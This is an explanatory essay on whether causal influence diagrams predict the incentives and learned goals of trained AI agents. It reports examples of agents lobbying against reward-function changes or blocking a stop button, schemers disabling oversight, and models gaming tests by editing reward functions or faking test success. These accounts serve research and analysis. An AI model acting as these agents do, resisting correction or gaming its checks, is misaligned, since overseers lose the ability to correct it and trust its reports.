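A more serious problem is that a diagram can have all the relevant nodes and still not distinguish a safe agent from an unsafe one. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) describes such a case. An agent runs a car factory for 25 steps, and people can use an input terminal to replace its reward function. At first a petrol car is worth 2 and an electric car 1. After the sixth step, people change the value of a petrol car to −2.

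In each step the agent can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and use the rest of its resources to lobby for delaying the change. If one step of lobbying delays the change by one step, the agent gives up 2 in value and gets another step worth 20 instead of 10, so an ordinary agent lobbies. In the simulations, it prevented the change when its lobbying was powerful enough.

Holtman's safer agent receives compensation when the reward function changes:

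(value of continuing under the old function) − (value of continuing under the new one).

With 19 steps left, and ignoring the discount on later rewards, this is 19 × 20 − 19 × 10 = 190. The agent then earns another 190 from electric cars, which makes 380, the same as if nothing had changed. Its total is 500 no matter when the change comes, minus 2 for each step of lobbying, and in this factory it never lobbied.

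The same diagram describes both agents. Their actions affect the rest of the world, which affects the signal from the terminal, which affects the reward. The safer agent's reward function includes a compensation term, so the signal affects its reward in two ways that cancel out. The diagram doesn't show this because an arrow into the reward node shows only that a variable affects the reward, not how. Giving the compensation its own node would make the agents' diagrams differ, but the path from the signal to the reward would remain.

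*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* claims that the diagrams contain enough information to infer incentives directly from the graph. That claim needs qualifying here, because the incentive's absence depends on the numbers and can't be inferred from the graph.

The safer agent did lobby in a second version of the factory, when each step of lobbying delayed a decision by between 0.4 and 0.8 steps, but not when its lobbying was weaker or stronger. In this version, people would attack the petrol-car machinery if the agent ignored the new reward function for three steps. The agent does not ignore it, but its compensation depends on what an agent that did so would earn. Delaying the change also delays this hypothetical attack, which can benefit the agent.

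Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the difference visible by drawing two diagrams for each agent. The learning world shows how the agent acts and gathers observations, and the planning world shows the model it uses to decide what to do. The two agents he compares have the same learning world, in which an agent can either make ten paperclips or use a terminal to enter a new reward function that gives a reward of 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ for every later step. An agent whose planning world includes the terminal's effect on later rewards enters the new function.

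The safer agent has the TI-ignoring design, so in its planning world the terminal's future signals affect neither later rewards nor later actions. Both choices then lead to the same reward in the next step, so the agent makes the ten paperclips now. Holtman states that the agent behaves exactly like his 2020 agent. A missing path now shows what was inside a formula in the single diagram, so the result of a comparison can depend on how the designer chose to write the objective.

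The missing path covers only the terminal's signal, so the agent could still turn the terminal's metal into paperclips. Holtman suggests placing the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent an easier supply of scrap metal. He also describes a related agent whose planning world omits its stop button. That agent gains nothing directly by blocking the button. But if it planned to threaten people into making paperclips, it might block the button first, because people who could still press it would be less likely to give in.

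### How strong the incentives are

A graph does not show the size of an incentive, so a comparison also needs a model of the rewards. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, provide one for a system in which a solver answers questions and an auditor decides whether to have an answer checked. They borrow it from the economics of crime, in which offenders weigh their gain against the chance and consequences of being caught. They use "incentive" to mean that the training signal makes a behaviour more likely.

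Let p be the probability of an audit and h the probability that the solver answers honestly. The solver receives r₊ for an answer that passes or goes unchecked and r₋ for one that fails, and gains an extra Ω from a misleading answer. The auditor earns c for catching a misleading answer, loses f for auditing an honest one, and pays k for every audit. The two incentives are

solver's incentive to be honest: p(r₊ − r₋) − Ω

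auditor's incentive to audit: c − k − h(c + f).

With the invented values r₊ = 1, r₋ = −1, Ω = 0.5, c = 1, f = 0.2 and k = 0.1, the solver does better by being honest when the auditor checks more than 25% of answers, and the auditor does better by checking when the solver is honest less than 75% of the time. If the developer raises the penalty by setting r₋ to −3, checking 12.5% of answers is enough to deter the solver from dishonesty. The auditor's threshold stays at 75%, so at the point where neither gains by changing its behaviour, the solver is still honest 75% of the time and the auditor checks half as many answers as before.

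Agarwal and colleagues show that training may not settle at this point. When the solver is mostly honest, the auditor no longer gains from auditing and does it less often, so the solver can again gain from misleading answers. They conclude that developers should keep adjusting the rewards during training. A causal diagram would show the path from the solver's answer through the auditor to the reward, but not this cycle.

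The model also indicates how good a debate has to be if it supplies the verdict. The solver's incentive to be honest becomes p(t − u)(r₊ − r₋) − Ω, where t and u are the shares of misleading and honest answers that the judge rejects. With the sound critic from the debate example, t is 0.70 and u is 0.25, so under the original penalty the solver gains from honesty only if the auditor sends more than about 56% of answers to debate. With the critic that fools the judge, the debate has the same diagram but u rises to 0.65, and the incentive is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 even if every answer is audited.

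To keep the auditor from flagging nothing, Agarwal and colleagues propose that the judge also review a random share of the answers that the auditor did not flag. A missed error can then lead to a penalty for the auditor as well as the solver. Random review alone does not guarantee honesty, because the penalty may be too small, or the auditor may flag correct answers more often than wrong ones.

They tested adaptive rewards on programming problems, using two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model as solver and auditor. The solver could decline to answer, and a controller chose among eight sets of rewards based on recent results. The share of problems on which the solver submitted wrong code fell from 62% to 29%. It stayed near 60% under two fixed sets of rewards and when the solver trained alone. On a separate benchmark the rate was 57%, compared with 84% under a fixed reward for correctness,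 but the solver declined more often and solved fewer problems overall. Each method had only one training run, and the researchers could check answers by running the code. The experiment therefore supports adjusting rewards where answers are checkable, but does not show how well a controller would do if it had to rely on a judge that the solver could mislead.

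## Whether trained agents act on the incentives in the diagram

An incentive in a causal influence diagram concerns every policy that maximises the training objective. Developers deploy one trained network, which may not maximise anything. How well the diagram predicts that network's behaviour depends on the policy the network learned in training.

### The case for using the diagram

Training makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. If an agent sometimes misleads its rater, and this earns more reward than honest work, training will make it mislead the rater more often. Several experiments fit this account. In one, a debate critic's reward overrode its prompt, and in others, chatbots learned to manipulate the users who rated them.

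Developers usually freeze a model's parameters before people use it, and it receives no reward after that. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* argues that incentives still help to predict the model's behaviour, because the frozen agent keeps acting as if it were optimising its training reward. Similarly, a system trained on fixed labels keeps answering as if its answers could not affect events, even when people act on those answers.

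This argument relies on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, in which we treat a system as an agent with goals if doing so predicts its behaviour well, whether or not anything inside the system corresponds to those goals. The paper acknowledges that the stance is less useful for studying mistakes that come from limited reasoning or inputs designed to confuse a system. The stance also fits poorly when a system starts out pursuing goals and then breaks down or modifies itself into something less purposeful.

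When the paper appeared on an online forum, a reader objected to the claim about frozen agents. The reader pointed out that the objective an observer would infer from a trained agent's behaviour often differs from the one it was trained on. The researchers called this a fair point and agreed they should probably weaken the claim somewhat.

### A learned goal can differ from the training objective

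The objection draws on *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which distinguishes what a system is optimised for from what it optimises. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer chose its shape for that purpose, but the cap doesn't search for ways to do so. A neural network might search, by predicting the results of several plans and choosing the best by some criterion. That criterion is its learned goal, which Hubinger and colleagues call the mesa-objective. Programmers specify the training objective, but the learned goal is whatever criterion training happened to find that scored well.

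One example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. An agent whose goal is to reach doors and one whose goal is to reach red things earn the same reward in every training maze. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, the first agent goes to a door and the second goes to a red object. Both navigate equally well, so the second agent competently pursues the wrong goal.

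In a causal diagram of the training objective, the reward depends on reaching a door, not on the colour of the object. For the agent that pursues red objects, the utility node should depend on colour instead. The tests for incentives are still valid, but applying them to this diagram gives the wrong answer about the agent because the utility node is wrong.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the problem of outer alignment, matching the training objective to what the designers want, from inner alignment, matching the agent's learned goal to that objective. Debate, CIRL and the other proposals mainly address outer alignment. A developer could choose an objective that creates no incentive to deceive and still train an agent that has learned some other goal.

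### Reward as a cause of behaviour

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) doubts that reinforcement learning will usually produce agents that care mainly about reward. He means agents that would reliably choose reward if they could either get the reward or complete the task, but not both.

In his example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Before each press, the robot recognises rubbish, picks it up and moves it, so the reward strengthens those processes. The robot may later discover that the button causes reward, but training has never strengthened a habit of seeking the button. It may even have a reason to avoid the button, because a robot that wants rubbish cleared away can predict that pressing it would train it to press buttons instead. A TI-considering agent reasons the same way when it protects its reward function.

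Turner answers the objection that training selects for agents with high reward by arguing that it selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot earns reward only when it reaches its goal, and the goal is the only red object, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected people for passing on their genes without making this their main aim.

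Some theorems guarantee that a learner will find the policy with the highest reward, but only if it explores thoroughly. Langlois and Everitt's result about Q-learning, for instance, assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Turner points out that a robot that did this in the real world would soon destroy itself.

A note he added in 2023 restricts his argument to policy-gradient methods in which the agent does not plan with a model of its environment. The argument does not cover, for example, an agent built for current-reward-function optimisation, which pursues a reward function by design. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question, reports that the writer Gwern defended the opposite view for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

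Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments. He had assumed that an agent would know nothing about reward early on, so training could not strengthen its thoughts about reward. But a language model has already read about reward before its reinforcement learning begins.

### Three questions about one maze

Suppose a maze with red doors also contains a terminal, and typing a long code into it sets the reward to 10. An untrained agent reaches a door in half of its attempts and wanders about in nearly all the rest. It types the code once in a million attempts. A simple policy-gradient method changes an action's score, on average, in proportion to

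(probability of the action) × (its reward − the average reward).

The average reward here is about 0.5.

| Behaviour | Reward | Probability | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wander | 0 | about 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Reach a red door | 1 | about 0.5 | +0.25 |
| Type the code | 10 | 0.000001 | +0.0000095 |

These invented numbers separate three questions:

- *What does the objective reward?* Typing the code earns the most, so a policy that maximises reward uses the terminal.
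- *What does training reinforce?* It reinforces going to red doors. Even if the agent went on exploring as it did at the start, it would have only about a 1% chance of ever typing the code in 10,000 attempts.
- *What does the agent intend?* It may want to reach doors or red things, and its behaviour in these mazes cannot show which.

The causal diagram shows only which incentives the objective creates. It is a better guide to the results of training when the agent tries the rewarded strategy more often. If an agent that had read about computers tried the code once in a hundred attempts, that action's score would change by about 0.09, nearly half the change for reaching a door. The agent would then try the code more often, so the score would rise even faster.

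### Short-sighted training can produce a planner

The same distinction applies to myopic training. MONA removes the reward for preparing a later hack, but the trained network may still plan ahead. An overseer who approves actions for their likely consequences rewards agents that can predict those consequences.

For any approval function M, there is a reward function under which an ordinary far-sighted learner would value every action exactly as M does:

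R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′).

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is the highest approval available there. Suppose outlining a report gets an approval of 9, the best next step would get 10, and γ is 0.9. The equivalent reward for the outline is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. A far-sighted learner adds 0.9 × 10 for the next step, so it values the outline at 9, the same as the approval. Learning to plan could therefore help an agent under either kind of training, and after deployment the agent might use that ability to pursue whatever goal it has learned.

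The equivalence no longer holds if the agent can influence its feedback, because ordinary training then reinforces the steps that lead to an opportunity for tampering, while MONA does not. MONA therefore still has a benefit, but that benefit concerns what training reinforces. In a forum debate about myopic training, one of its defenders accepted that it was not particularly likely to produce short-sighted thinking. He argued instead that small mistakes in approving individual actions are less likely to reward a catastrophe than small mistakes in a long-term reward.

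### Testing what an agent intends

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to investigate an agent's goals. In the simplest form of its definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed under it. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. The destruction of Alice's car is a side effect, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

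For a policy π and an alternative π̂, the condition is

E[U(π)] ≤ E[U(π̂, Y(π))],

where Y(π) means that the outcomes in Y are fixed at the values they would have under π. An agent may have several reasons for an action, none of which is enough alone. The full definition therefore looks for the smallest set of outcomes that satisfies the condition.

Ward and colleagues prove that the graphical test for intention is the same as the path test for an instrumental control incentive, though the two concepts can differ in a particular case. In the recommender example, the system that maximised clicks had an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion. But it would still show the polarising post if the user were going to become polarised anyway, because that post would have a click probability of 0.9, against 0.5 for the neutral one. Under their definition, the system therefore intends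 the clicks but not the polarisation.

The diagram in this definition represents the agent's beliefs about the world, which are hard to inspect. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural test, in which an observer fixes an outcome and checks whether the agent acts differently. The observer doesn't need to know the agent's goal. The two definitions agree if the agent responds optimally to every such intervention and departs from its alternative policy only when it strictly gains by doing so.

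They apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and earns reward for collecting a coin at the far right. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of the trained agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not, on its own, the reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained on levels with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end of the level when the coin was in front of it, so by this test it did intend to get the coin. Both agents were rewarded for getting the coin, but their different training levels gave them different goals.

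Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, an older language model. A user wrote that they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. The model told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended aspirin. The change suggests that it had intended to get the user medical help. In another conversation, the researchers told the model to make the user say "banana". It stopped trying once the user said the word, but carried on if the user said "apple" instead.

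The test can mislead when the intervention changes more than the outcome. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive from French, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. The added sentence may instead have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was about, or give more weight to avoiding harm. There is also no precise standard for how much a language model's answer must change to count as a different policy.

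### Different motives behind the same behaviour

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a causal model of which motives training selects. A later post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains that the causal model's diagram shows the possible consequences of actions chosen by a "cognitive pattern", some part of the AI's thinking that drives its behaviour. One of those consequences is that the pattern still has influence after deployment. Training should tend to keep the patterns whose actions do most to bring this about.

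At least three kinds of motive fit that description. A reward-seeker wants reward, or something close to it, for its own sake. A schemer wants power for some long-term goal and performs well in training so that it will reach deployment with that goal intact. A kludge is a collection of narrower aims that happened to earn reward in training, such as making tests pass or pleasing the user. An agent with any of these motives will cheat on a test if cheating is the behaviour that training rewards most.

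These agents may behave very differently later. The post predicts that a capable schemer would try to disable oversight or influence how developers train future models. A capable reward-seeker might find new ways to get reward as they became available. A kludge is less likely to pursue an unfamiliar strategy competently, because its aims suit the situations it encountered in training.

Ward and colleagues' test could in principle tell these motives apart, for example in a coding agent that cheats on its tests, believes what people tell it about the situation, and cheats deliberately only when it gains by doing so.

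| Motive | If it gets full marks whatever it does | If it reaches deployment unchanged whatever its marks |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | stops cheating | keeps cheating |
| Scheming | stops cheating | stops cheating |
| Kludge that includes a habit of cheating | keeps cheating | keeps cheating |

A schemer that suspected it was being tested would have a reason to imitate an agent with one of the other motives. Motives can also change after training. The post on the selection model says that the model leaves out an AI system's reflection on its own aims, which might be the main influence on them. It also says that systems will probably influence one another's motives once they have better memory and can communicate more effectively.

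### How far reward hacking spreads

Experiments on language models have tested whether agents that learn one kind of reward hacking go on to do something worse. In 2024, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a Claude model on a series of tasks that progressed from flattery towards an opportunity to edit its own reward function. The model edited the function in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. This shows that the progression is possible, but Turner takes its rarity as evidence that the model had little interest in reward itself. He distinguishes seeking the reward signal from finding an unintended way to score well, such as writing the expected answers to tests directly into a program. Most observed reward hacking is of the second kind.

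In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat in the company's own coding environments then behaved badly in unrelated tests. They sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their developers' aims. Preventing the cheating avoided this, and so did more varied safety training and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable.

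Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce the result with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained two Olmo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models, with between 7 and 120 billion parameters, on programming problems with three deliberate loopholes. In one setting, the prompt described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them. In another, the models first trained on about 70,000 invented articles and papers that described the loopholes, then on the programming problems with prompts that did not mention the loopholes.

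All four models learned to cheat under most training settings with the prompts, but only the Olmo models did with the articles. The table shows how often these models behaved badly afterwards, both on average over six tests and in Frame Colleague, the test with the highest or joint-highest rate.

| Model and training run | Average over six tests | Frame Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% |
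| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% |

In the first run, Frame Colleague accounts for about 10.8 of the 12.8 points. Golechha and colleagues also trained models in the same way but with the loopholes closed. Olmo 32B behaved significantly worse than its counterpart without loopholes. The comparison was less clear for Olmo 7B, because its counterpart had also become slightly worse. The researchers conclude that cheating was consistent but broader misbehaviour was not.

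Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found even less. They trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 in coding environments that required many different tricks, without telling them about any loopholes. GPT-OSS learned, for example, to replace the program that ran its tests with one that always reported success. Both models then cheated more often in some new environments, including a chess test. But on the six tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used, their rates of bad behaviour stayed near zero, except on one that Kimi had sometimes failed before training and still failed afterwards.

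The researchers tried to cause broader misbehaviour by telling the models partway through training that cheating was profoundly unsafe and unacceptable. The models cheated less for a while and then resumed cheating, but still showed no broader misbehaviour.

Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a set of tricks and a mild tendency to use them. A model with a strong drive for reward should have looked for loopholes everywhere, but these models often tried one exploit and gave up. In one new environment, a maze, they could have searched the computer for the file that calculated the reward. They rarely looked, but when they found the file, they exploited it successfully. Yudelson and Ivanov caution that the training may have been too short, or too narrow because nearly all of it involved software, and that training Kimi was less successful.

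The invented articles may explain part of the difference between the studies. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that such articles lead a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait, perhaps one belonging to a malicious character. Golechha and colleagues found that the articles alone, before any reinforcement learning, made two of their four models behave worse, although MacDiarmid and colleagues had seen no such effect. A model's existing associations with cheating may therefore influence what it learns from being rewarded for cheating. Earlier dispositions also seem to have mattered in the loan experiment, where reversing the monitor's reward did not stop the agent from hiding nationality in its tone.

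A model's written reasoning does not reliably show its motives. GPT-OSS often wrote that it would cheat before doing so, while Kimi cheated without saying it would. Golechha and colleagues found that some models worked on an honest solution in their reasoning and then cheated anyway. This was more common when training penalised a model more heavily for departing from its original behaviour.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a security evaluation seemed mainly concerned with how the evaluation was scored. A reward-seeker, a schemer and a kludge could all show that concern.

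A causal diagram can predict which behaviour training will favour once the agent tries it. For the maze that Yudelson and Ivanov used, it would correctly predict that further training in that maze would reinforce searching for the reward file. It would not predict whether the model would search for such a file in a new environment, or what its goal would be if it did.
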